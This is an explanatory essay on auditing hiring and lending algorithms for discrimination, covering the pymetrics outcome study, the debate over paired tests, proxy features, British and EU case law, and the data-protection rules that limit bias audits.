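Bommasani and colleagues, at Stanford and two other American universities, show how much these choices matter in practice. They obtained 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people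 already doing the job. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, which is above 0.8. The company's researchers had also pooled the data and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

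The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 showed adverse impact. Some of these would be false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter standard designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions. That left 82 of the 772 positions (10.6%) for Black applicants and 47 of 883 (5.3%) for Asian applicants.

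The flagged positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. The table gives the figures for Black applicants in six occupations, after the correction. (More than half of the 772 positions had no occupation code.)

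| Occupation | Impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 5 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 16 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 8 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 2 |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 2 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.83 | 41 | 3 |

Architecture and engineering is the only occupation below 0.8. Computing passes overall, but one in six computing positions fails. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told a human resources magazine that a model's averages look balanced if it selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

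Separate tests are the better guide to discrimination here, because a person applies for a particular job and can be unlawfully rejected for it whatever the results for other jobs. The 1978 federal guidelines, which the EEOC has since rescinded, also assessed adverse impact job by job. New York's official guidance for Local Law 144 instead gives a worked example that, as Bommasani and colleagues read it, merges a vendor's data from several employers. An employer could then publish a reassuring ratio based mostly on other companies' applicants.

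About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so many positions had too few applicants of known race to test, and the researchers think they undercounted adverse impact as a result. They are probably right about the number of positions affected, but the percentage could be higher or lower than 10.6%. They also could not tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Their results therefore justify an investigation but do not establish that any employer broke the law. Tools that read CVs may also behave differently from ones that score games.

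Even so, the results show the risk of relying on checks made before a tool is used. The games did not ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built, but gaps still appeared when real people applied.

The study also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were turned down for all of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. No comparison of racial groups would reveal this pattern, and the people affected need not share any protected characteristic.

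### Whether a paired test can change only sex or race

A paired test avoids many of these problems because the tester invents the applicants and assigns each one to a group. It also seems to change only the applicant's sex or race, which would match the legal idea of causation. In *Bostock* (2020), quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the US Supreme Court explained that a test of causation directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

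Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it cannot. Their main target is a type of causal diagram that researchers use to separate the effect of sex from the effects of other things, but they believe most interpretations of paired tests make the same mistake. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. To isolate the effect of sex, a test must treat it as a trait that can change while everything else about the person stays the same.
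2. Sex as a social category is partly made up of the things the test holds fixed, such as the careers people associate with men and women.
3. Changing sex "alone" therefore changes what those other things mean.
4. So a tester must decide which similarities entitle two people to equal treatment, and this is a moral judgement that data cannot make.

They support the second premise with a comparison to religion. Believing in the resurrection is part of what being Catholic means, not something that being Catholic causes, so it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism would have without that belief. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in our society.

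They add that this makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but the rejection would not reinforce a social disadvantage, because earlobes do not affect which subjects people are encouraged to study or how others judge them.

One response is that a paired test only needs to change what the decision-maker believes about someone's sex or race, which is clearly possible. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend the objection to this version. They cite studies showing that distinctively Black names also trigger beliefs about social class and criminal records. They also describe a prosecutor who receives two files, one for a Black suspect and one for a white suspect, both arrested in the same poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn.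 The prosecutor may find the location unremarkable for the Black suspect but surprising for the white suspect.

The same can happen with two CVs that are identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's. If both include a two-year gap in employment, a language model might associate her gap with having children and his with being unable to find work. The model may therefore interpret the gap differently even though the tester has held it constant.

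Barach's audit method shows how the moral judgement in the fourth premise can enter a formula. The method divides the information about a candidate into merit and signals of protected characteristics, then changes the signals while keeping merit fixed. In the census data, Barach counts weekly working hours as merit. Many women work fewer paid hours because they care for children, so another auditor might treat the hours as part of the disadvantage. The formula works with either choice, but the choice could change which decisions it flags.

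Kasirzadeh (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, also warns that imagining someone with a different race or gender can require an incoherent theory of what these categories are. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that to call an act discriminatory is to judge it as well as describe it, so finding a causal effect cannot be enough to establish discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say explicitly that empirical tests of discrimination are neither impossible nor misguided, but they ask researchers to state and defend their assumptions.

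The main reply, from Weinberger (2023) in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, is that a paired test changes a signal of race, such as a name, so it does not need to change anyone's race. If the employer's response changes, race has affected the decision through that signal.

Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see whether bids fall. Authenticity matters because of social conventions about art, but the test still works. So even if race is a product of social practices, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann believe, a test of its signals might still work.

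A name used to signal race has to be one that people associate with that race. For their 2004 study of American employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find names that were much more common among Black or white people, then asked people in a survey which race they associated with each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately Black names in the records, because the people surveyed did not see them that way.

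This reply refutes the claim that paired tests are impossible, but it doesn't refute the fourth premise. Weinberger accepts that a tester who holds qualifications fixed assumes that employers may fairly consider them, even where past discrimination has affected who has them. The method also can't separate the effects of race and class when one name suggests both.

The law settles some questions about what to hold fixed when comparing groups. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If we change his sex and keep his husband, we get a woman married to a man, who would have kept her job. If we change his sex and keep the marriage same-sex, we get a woman married to a woman, who would also have been fired. Only the first comparison makes the firing sex discrimination. The Supreme Court chose that comparison in *Bostock*, a choice that no experiment could settle.

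Similarly, under British law, an employer who marks a woman down for an employment gap because he assumes it was for childcare, and would not assume the same about a man, has treated her worse because of her sex. It is no defence that the two gaps meant different things to him. A paired test that finds lower scores for the woman's CV is therefore evidence of direct discrimination, even though her name changed the meaning of other lines in the CV.

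British law covers discrimination by perception, so a white applicant whom an employer treats worse after mistaking them for Black has suffered racial discrimination, though Weinberger considers the opposite view defensible. A paired test in Britain therefore does not depend on whether the name matches the applicant's actual race.

Paired tests become less reliable as the number of signals grows. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's words and copied her gestures while a woman did the same for Donald Trump. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This is uncertain evidence that viewers had not been biased against Clinton as a woman, because people judge a smiling man and a smiling woman differently. Perhaps the actor should have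 smiled less, but it is hard to say where such adjustments should stop.

Testing software that reads CVs is much more like the résumé study than the debate, because a tester can inspect every word the software receives. Software that scores video interviews processes voices, faces and gestures, so a tester who tried to change only the candidate's apparent sex would face the same problem as the directors of the play.

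## How a system can use a characteristic it was never given

An employer that wants to prevent sex discrimination might delete the sex column from its records before training a CV screener on them. This rarely removes the information. A CV that mentions a girls' school, maternity leave and the captaincy of a women's hockey team still shows that the applicant is a woman. If the employer favoured men in the past, the screener can learn to give lower scores to CVs with those details.

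Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness". Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues explain in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (2025) that it fails because other features in the data repeat what the deleted column contained, a problem called redundant encoding. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected characteristic.

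Deleting the column also doesn't change the outcome the system learns to predict. In one widely used US census dataset, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000 a year. A model that predicts these incomes accurately will predict high incomes for a larger share of men than of women, whether or not it has a sex column.

### Where the information comes from

Some features coincide with a protected characteristic by definition. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, looked for proxies in the same census data, which describe 48,842 people in 1994. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder:

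| Relationship | Women | Men | Share who are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 | Under 0.1% |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 | 99.9% |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 | 77% |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 | 47% |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 | 46% |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 | 45% |

The categories "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex (the four exceptions are probably recording errors). They cover 45% of the people in the data. For those people, a sex column adds almost nothing to a model that has the relationship column.

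Other features are only correlated with the characteristic. Both men and women can be "unmarried", but women make up 77% of that category and 33% of the whole dataset. A model that marked down people in that category would therefore affect women disproportionately, though it would also affect 1,197 men. Postcodes work in the same way where neighbourhoods are ethnically segregated. American companies once refused to serve areas they considered risky because of the residents' race, a practice known as redlining. The strength of such a proxy depends on the population, so postcodes may be a good guide to ethnicity in one city but useless in another.

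A system can infer a characteristic by combining many features that are each only weakly related to it. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men are interested in a particular subject. Someone who guessed sex from that interest alone would be right 60% of the time. With ten features of this strength, independent of one another within each sex, guessing the sex that most of them point to would be right for about 73% of people. With a hundred, it would be right for about 98%. Real features overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly, but a person's browsing history may contain thousands of them.

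Sometimes two features are enough to reveal a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that took only boys until a certain year and then began to admit girls. Having attended the school and being over a certain age are each weak signs of sex, but everyone who meets both conditions is a man. Location data can be even more revealing, because some advertising technology can place a phone to within a metre, which is accurate enough to tell the men's toilets in a building from the women's.

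Finally, a system can disadvantage a group because its developers chose the wrong outcome to predict. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted their medical costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) compared Black and white patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores as a result.

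Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. These figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, Obermeyer and colleagues warned that they might not apply elsewhere. The team later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm.

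A biased target does the most damage when combined with proxies. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into the training data of seven datasets. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and strengthened or weakened the proxies. They then tested the models on data without these faults. Removing members of the group led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, but combining proxies with false labels could be far more harmful.

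Suppose the training data wrongly record half of the good female applicants as unsuitable. A model whose inputs carry no information about sex would rate all applicants lower as a result, but one whose inputs include good proxies for sex could rate only women lower.

### How testers look for proxies

Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, which is how well a feature can stand in for a protected characteristic, from proxy use, which is how much the feature affects the system's output. An outcome audit can reveal proxy capacity without identifying the proxy. For example, the pymetrics hiring models used the results of games, yet they recommended Black and white applicants at different rates for some jobs. The game results must therefore have carried some information about race, but the difference in rates alone does not show which results carried it or why.

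A more direct way to measure capacity is to predict the characteristic from the system's inputs. For a CV screener and sex, a tester would:

1. collect a sample of applicants whose sex is known;
2. train a second model to predict their sex from the information the screener receives;
3. try this model on applicants who were not in its training data;
4. measure how well it separates women from men.

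For the last step, Ceccon and colleagues use AUC, which here is the probability that the second model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Weerts and colleagues recommend that the second model be the same type as the screener. A table of simple correlations might miss a proxy that a neural network screener could pick up from a complicated combination of features.

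An average score can also be low even when a proxy reveals the characteristic of some people. Weerts and colleagues measured the association between sex and the relationship column on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). The score was only 0.271, because the column is much less informative about people who are neither husbands nor wives. Testers can search for proxies within smaller groups, but the more combinations they try, the more false alarms they will get. For example, all 23 people in the census data who were born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but a sample of 23 is too small to show that the same is true of everyone born there.

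The main limitation of this method is that it measures only whether a system could infer a characteristic from its inputs, not whether it does. A computer can often predict skin colour from a photograph of a face, but a system that processes photographs does not necessarily rely on skin colour. Similarly, a second model might be able to predict sex from the hobbies listed in the CVs that a warehouse's screener receives. The screener would probably give hobbies little weight if they did not help to predict who would be good at the job.

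To check whether a system uses a suspected proxy, a tester can run a paired test. Suppose a screener gives a CV 72 points, then gives it 64 when "captain of the hockey team" becomes "captain of the women's hockey team". The added word has lowered the applicant's score by eight points. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, she also loses an interview. The tester can do this without knowing how the screener works, as long as they can submit CVs and see the scores.

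Testing features one at a time, whether by altering a feature or by removing it and retraining the system, works less well when several features carry the same information. Imagine a lender that approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Asian applicants. It removes postcodes, retrains its model and finds that the gap is still nine percentage points. Postcodes may have mattered more than this small drop suggests, because the new model may have recovered the same information from applicants' schools and employers. If the lender removed only one of these three features at a time, each could appear harmless even though together they caused most of the gap.

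Photographs and free text are harder still, because the proxy may be a pattern spread over many pixels or words. A saliency map marks the pixels to which a model's output is most sensitive. If it highlights a face, the model could be responding to skin colour or to something else about the face. Weerts and colleagues say that a proper test would need pictures that differed only in skin colour.

Changing only one feature can also miss the effects it has through other features. Suppose a hiring model gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. If a tester changes an applicant's degree from history to computer science, the score barely moves. But computer science students start programming earlier, so someone who had taken that degree would have more experience and a higher score. To capture this indirect effect, researchers draw a diagram with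 arrows from causes to effects and follow every path from the degree to the score.

A causal diagram can also help explain why a feature predicts the outcome. Weerts and colleagues discuss a definition by Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for features whose predictive power comes from the protected characteristic. For example, women tend to drive more safely than men, so a car insurer with no direct measure of careful driving might find that part-time workers make fewer claims because more of them are women.

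They would not use the term for a hiring model that favours a wide vocabulary, even if religious applicants score lower on average. In this hypothetical example, education widens people's vocabulary and makes them less likely to be religious. Vocabulary therefore predicts qualifications because of education, and would do so even if education had no effect on religion.

The weakness of the causal method is that someone has to decide where to draw the arrows, and the same data often fit several diagrams. An insurer could argue that part-time workers make fewer claims because they commute less. If so, part-time work would predict claims even among people of the same sex. Comparing part-time and full-time women would help test this explanation, but only if the insurer had recorded its customers' sex.

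### Names, wording and dialect

A language model that reads whole CVs has no sex column to delete. Developers train it on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. To predict whether "he" or "she" will follow a sentence about Emily, the model has to learn which names usually belong to women. It can likewise learn to associate names, places and turns of phrase with ethnicity, religion, age or region, even though nobody has labelled the text with them.

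Names are the easiest of these clues to study. Gaebler and colleagues' models could usually identify an invented applicant's intended race and gender, which is evidence that models can infer these characteristics. Gao and colleagues' 2026 experiment is better evidence that models use them, because it measured decisions. The newer models that showed no racial gap had probably learned much the same associations as those that favoured Black names. They may not have used those associations in these decisions, or they may have favoured white names for some jobs and Black names for others, so that the effects cancelled out.

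Removing the name from a CV or letter leaves other text that can still indicate the writer's gender. A tester can easily check whether the word "women's" lowers a CV's score, but Weerts and colleagues think it is difficult to do the same for writing style. Nobody can list all the habits that make a letter more likely to be a woman's and then change only those.

Dialect poses a similar problem. A cover letter that offers to work "outwith office hours" was probably written by a Scot. The tester could replace "outwith" with "outside" and compare the scores. If the score rose, the model might have been responding to the writer's origin, or it might have favoured words more common in successful applications. This uncertainty matters less in a claim of indirect discrimination, because after *Essop* the claimant need not explain why the disadvantage arises.

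### When using a proxy is direct discrimination

Direct discrimination usually cannot be justified, so a company that discriminates directly by using a proxy cannot defend itself by showing that the proxy makes its system more accurate. The EU's Court of Justice took this view of sex itself in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it ruled against setting insurance premiums by sex even though sex helps to predict claims.

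In the leading British case on proxies, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, the council gave free entry to its swimming pool to anyone who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay. The Court of Appeal held that this was not direct discrimination, because the council's reason for charging him was not his sex. In 1990 a majority of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed, holding that the council's motive was irrelevant because the pension age itself treated men and women differently.

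Men aged 65 or over also swam free, so the rule did not disadvantage all men, but everyone between 60 and 64 who had to pay was a man. The UK Supreme Court's *Lee v Ashers Baking Company Ltd and others* (2018) calls this an "exact correspondence" between pension age and sex. In its second example, the owners of a business let double rooms to married couples but not to civil partners. Only opposite-sex couples could marry at the time, so the policy was direct discrimination because of sexual orientation.

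In *Lee v Ashers*, a bakery had refused to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage". The court held that support for gay marriage is not a proxy for sexual orientation, because gay, straight and bisexual people can all support it. On this approach, a British lender would be discriminating directly if its model marked down anyone recorded as a wife. If the model marked down a largely Bangladeshi postcode, the discrimination would be indirect, because the postcode's other residents would lose points too.

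The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, reaches the same conclusion about postcodes in its 2022 guidance for public bodies. Lewis Silkin's *A change is hopefully gonna come* (2022), a law firm's summary, describes an example from the guidance. A public body uses an algorithm to help award grants to community projects and finds that it turns down Bangladeshi and Pakistani projects more often than others. The body investigates and finds that the algorithm treats certain postcodes as a sign that a project will fail, and that more Bangladeshi and Pakistani people live in those areas. The guidance says this may be indirect discrimination if there is no good reason for it. The body found the problem by comparing results for different groups, which required knowing which communities the projects served.

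The regulator has since examined how employers target job advertisements on LinkedIn. According to the ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for an event with the regulator's head of AI compliance, a person's current employer, education and group memberships can all be hidden proxies. An employer who showed an advertisement only to members of certain engineering groups might reach few women without choosing to exclude them. The notice describes the risk as indirect discrimination. REC's *Targeted online advertising*, a guide from the British recruitment industry's professional body, warns that choosing to show the advertisement only to men would probably be direct discrimination, even if the employer's reason was that most previous recruits had been men.

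EU law may treat more proxies as direct discrimination than British law does. In *WABE* (2021), the Court of Justice held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous ones could be, because some religions require head coverings. The match with religion is not exact, since a person might also wear a large sign for political reasons. However, in *Jyske Finans* (2017) the same court refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin, because people born in one country can belong to many ethnic groups.

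Weerts and colleagues propose a two-part test. The claimant must first show that the proxy is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic. They read the cases as requiring more than a strong correlation. Courts tend to ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the characteristic. For example, Mr James, at 61, would already have reached pension age but for his sex.

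The claimant must then show that the proxy significantly influenced the worse treatment, though it need not be the main cause. In one British case, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her if she had been a man. The tribunal found that he dismissed her because the relationship had broken down, and that her sex was only part of the background.

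This test suits a category such as "wife", but the "but for" question draws a less clear line than it seems to. A woman might live in a largely Bangladeshi neighbourhood because her grandparents settled among other Bangladeshi families. She could say that but for her ethnicity she would live elsewhere, yet British courts would probably treat the postcode as a matter of indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that no court has expressly adopted their test and that the case law is inconsistent. They intend the test to identify the clearest cases and warn developers not to use it to certify a system as free of discrimination.

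Combinations of weak features are the hardest case. Suppose a screening system gives low scores to people with a certain pattern of hobbies, vocabulary and career breaks, and 98% of the people with that pattern are women. Under the British approach, the pattern does not correspond exactly to sex, because 2% are men. But a manager who used the same clues to guess which applicants were women, and rejected them for being women, would be discriminating directly. Any man rejected because the manager took him for a woman could also bring a claim, because British law covers discrimination by perception.

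The manager has a belief about the applicants' sex, and it is unclear what would count as the equivalent in a model. The employer could therefore escape a direct discrimination claim by leaving the same sorting to software, which seems odd. Weerts and colleagues find no clear test in the case law that could be applied to a machine, so they leave this form of direct discrimination aside. They still expect courts to accept at least some combinations, such as the school and age in their example, as inextricably linked proxies. For the pattern that is 98% female, indirect discrimination is the safer claim, though the employer may then be able to justify the screener.

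Rejected applicants also have difficulty proving that a system used a proxy. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Parviainen, 2024) identifies the burden of proof as a major obstacle, alongside uncertainty over which proxies count. An applicant usually sees only her own rejection. To show that a proxy influenced it, she would need to submit altered applications to the same system or obtain the employer's records.

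This argument is harder to make under American law, because disparate treatment requires either intent or an explicit classification by the protected characteristic. Most scholars have therefore assumed that a developer can avoid disparate treatment by leaving the characteristic out, unless the developer chooses a proxy to disadvantage a group.

### Whether developers should remove proxies

Removing proxies is a popular way to make a system fairer, and Ceccon and colleagues note that policymakers may come to expect it. But it also removes legitimate information, because almost every useful feature is a proxy to some extent. In the census data, occupation is more closely associated with sex than education is, but a lender has good reason to ask what a loan applicant does for a living. A lender that deleted occupation, income and working hours because they all differ between men and women would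 know very little about who could afford to repay. It might then refuse loans to women with secure, well-paid jobs.

This is a good argument against removing every proxy, but discrimination law does not require that. A warehouse that needs forklift drivers can require a forklift licence even if more men have one. A preference for applicants who play football would be much harder to defend, even if playing football had predicted success well among the warehouse's mostly male staff. But using a proxy that coincides with the characteristic, such as "wife", is direct discrimination, and the proxy's accuracy is no defence.

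A developer can also add better information. The car insurer that relied on part-time work had no direct measure of careful driving. If it recorded speeding and sudden braking, it might be able to drop part-time work from its model with little loss of accuracy.

The objection also depends on the system predicting the right outcome. A feature that helped the health algorithm predict costs could still have made it worse at finding the sickest patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses this case to examine how the choice of input features affects which patients are selected. Developers therefore need to correct a biased target before they use accuracy to decide which features to keep.

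They can then test each disputed feature or group of related features by building the system with and without it. Suppose a lender finds that removing postcodes, schools and employers together narrows the gap in approval rates between white and Asian applicants from ten percentage points to four, while the share of borrowers who default rises from 3% to 3.1%. The lender would struggle to argue that it needed those features. If removing income doubled the default rate and barely changed the gap, the lender would have a strong case for keeping it.

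## Whether auditors may hold the data

The lender in the last example could measure the gap in approval rates only because it knew which applicants were white and which were Asian. An outcome audit needs a record of each person's group, which many lenders and employers do not have. Privacy law restricts the collection of some of this information, and people may not trust a company that asks for it. A woman who applies for a job a year after treatment for depression might want someone to check that the screening software is fair to people like her, but still leave a question about her health blank because the employer that would run the check could also reject her.

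### Special category data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which British law largely copies, an organisation needs a legal basis to use any personal data. For ordinary data, such as age, an employer can often rely on its legitimate interest in checking that its software is fair. An organisation may use special category data only if an exception also applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because applicants may feel unable to refuse.

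The special categories overlap only partly with the protected characteristics. The table compares them with the six grounds in the EU's employment directives.

| Information about a person | Protected in EU employment law | Special category data |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes, as health data |
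| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Illness that is not a disability | No | Yes |
| Trade union membership | No | Yes |
| Regional origin | No | Usually not |

An employer can audit a CV screener for sex and age bias under the ordinary privacy rules, but needs an exception to do the same for ethnicity or disability. Data about a past illness that does not count as a disability also falls under the strict privacy rules, even though the anti-discrimination directives do not forbid the employer to reject people for that illness. An employer can record regional origin fairly easily, but the directives give it no reason to.

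Auditors may usually hold data on the region a person comes from, but the GDPR restricts special category data, which include data that reveal ethnic origin. Most people in the Romanian county of Harghita are ethnic Hungarians, so a record that an applicant grew up there might count as special category data.

British law has a separate exception for monitoring equality of opportunity, which covers data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU now has an exception specifically for testing AI systems.

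### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems use special category data to find and correct bias. In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that provision with the broader Article 4a. Article 4a took effect well before the Act's duty to examine data for bias, so that providers could lawfully prepare for that duty.

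Consider a company that sells a CV screener in Germany and wants to know whether it rejects more applicants of Turkish origin. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the company may use data on ethnic origin only so far as is strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The company limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for instance).
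3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the company controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The company's records explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

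The first condition raises the question of whether a paired test would be enough. The company could give the screener pairs of invented CVs with Turkish and German names, which would require no data about real people. It could argue that this test would miss bias linked to an applicant's school or neighbourhood. That is a good reason to run an outcome audit as well, but the company would probably have to run the paired test first and explain what the test could not detect.

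Read literally, the fourth condition stops an employer that buys the model from sending data on its applicants' ethnicity to the company that sells it or to an outside auditor. The employer could still do the calculation itself and share totals that identify nobody, but an auditor who saw only the totals could not check how the employer had classified people.

If the company deletes the data after correcting the screener and then updates the screener a year later, it will have to collect the data again to find out whether the bias has returned.

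Article 4a now also covers deployers (organisations that use an AI system) and providers of systems and models that are not high-risk. An employer that buys the screener can therefore test it on its own applicants. Both groups must meet the same six conditions, and they must be looking for the harmful or discriminatory kinds of bias that Article 10(2) lists.

The regulation justifies the extension on the grounds that bias can come from how an organisation uses a system, and that systems outside the high-risk category can also do harm. Its example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could in effect shut some groups out of public services. It calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest, one of the GDPR's grounds for using special category data.

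The EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, gave a joint opinion on the European Commission's draft in January 2026. They accepted the extension in principle but wanted legislators to confine it to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. They also objected that the draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Legislators restored "strictly" but set no minimum level of harm beyond the list of likely effects. The authorities' worry is reasonable, because almost any company that uses AI to deal with the public could say it needed to look for bias, and someone could steal or misuse each new dataset of people's religions or illnesses.

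The opposite risk, that companies will not test, seems more likely for now. Article 4a removes a legal obstacle for companies that already want to test, but gives others little reason to start. The paragraph that extends the exception also states that it "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". By not testing its screener for ethnic bias, an employer would avoid having to satisfy six conditions and the risk of discovering evidence that a rejected applicant could use against it.

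### The end of the American disability form

Until September 2026, a 2013 rule required larger US federal contractors to ask every applicant about disability on Form CC-305 before making a job offer, and to ask employees again every five years. People could answer yes or no, or decline to answer. Contractors then compared the share of disabled people in each group of jobs with a goal of 7%.

OFCCP's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026), a rule from the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, abolished the form, the duty to ask and the goal. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, notes that the White House budget office had renewed the form through 2029 only five weeks earlier.

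The department's main reason is that the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids employers to ask job applicants whether they are disabled. The form was voluntary, but OFCCP argues that the ADA restricts what employers may ask, even if applicants don't have to answer. It also worries that contractors would treat the 7% goal as a quota, although the old rules expressly banned quotas.

Opponents replied that when Congress passed the ADA, it knew contractors had a duty to recruit disabled people, and would have said so if it had meant to stop contractors from identifying disabled applicants. The EEOC also stated in its guidance that the ADA did not restrict these invitations, and a federal appeals court upheld the 2013 rule in 2014. The department answers that the appeals court deferred to the government's interpretation under a doctrine the Supreme Court has since overruled, and did not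 examine the conflict with the ADA.

The department has the stronger argument about the ADA's wording, at least for applicants, because the ban makes no exception for questions asked to promote equality. But the ban, which is meant to stop employers from rejecting disabled people, also makes it harder to find out whether their software does so.

It is unclear how far employers may still ask about disability. DirectEmployers says that contractors can ask voluntarily if they comply with the ADA. A law firm's note, *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* (Goldstein, 2026), concludes that they may no longer ask applicants and that the position for existing employees is unsettled. Goldstein's view is safer for employers to follow, given the department's reading of the ADA. He also points out that some state and local governments require their contractors to collect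 disability data, so a company could break a law whether or not it asks.

The AAPD (2026), a disability rights organisation, called the decision part of a concerted federal effort to reverse decades of progress on jobs for disabled Americans. Disability:IN, a non-profit that advises businesses, had urged the government to keep the form. A disabled man who supported the change wrote to the department that companies treated the 7% goal as a box-ticking exercise.

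The department suggests measures that do not require knowing who is disabled, such as removing unnecessary physical requirements from job descriptions and making online applications work with screen readers. An employer that tested its hiring software this way could find, for example, that blind applicants could not complete an assessment, but not whether the software gave lower scores to people whose illnesses had left gaps in their CVs.

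### The end of federal reports on race and sex

Since 1966, American companies with at least 100 employees had filed an annual report called the EEO-1 with the EEOC. The threshold for federal contractors was 50. Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the report counted workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. The EEOC's vote of 8 December 2026 ended these reports, along with similar ones from unions, state and local governments and public schools.

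The EEO-1 could not replace an audit of hiring software, because it counted employees, not applicants. If 15% of a company's engineers were women, the company might have rejected women unfairly or received few applications from them. But the figures helped investigators decide where to look. Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the EEOC, told NPR that losing them would make enforcement slower and less efficient. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic commissioner, voted against the change because she thought it would make discrimination harder to prove.

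The EEOC set out its reasons in a proposal in July 2026. It argued that:

- the Constitution restricts government rules that make employers classify people by race, and collecting data from every large employer is too broad when most of them face no relevant complaint;
- the racial categories are arbitrary;
- employers who see an imbalance may try to correct it by discriminating against white people or men;
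- the reports cost more than they are worth.

The proposal supports the second point with the categories' history. None of the minority groups in the first EEO-1 included people with origins in Southeast Asia. Instructions for two related reports in 1973 and 1974 counted them as white, and by 1978 they were classified as "Asian or Pacific Islander". The categories also prevent comparisons within a group, such as between Korean and Indian employees.

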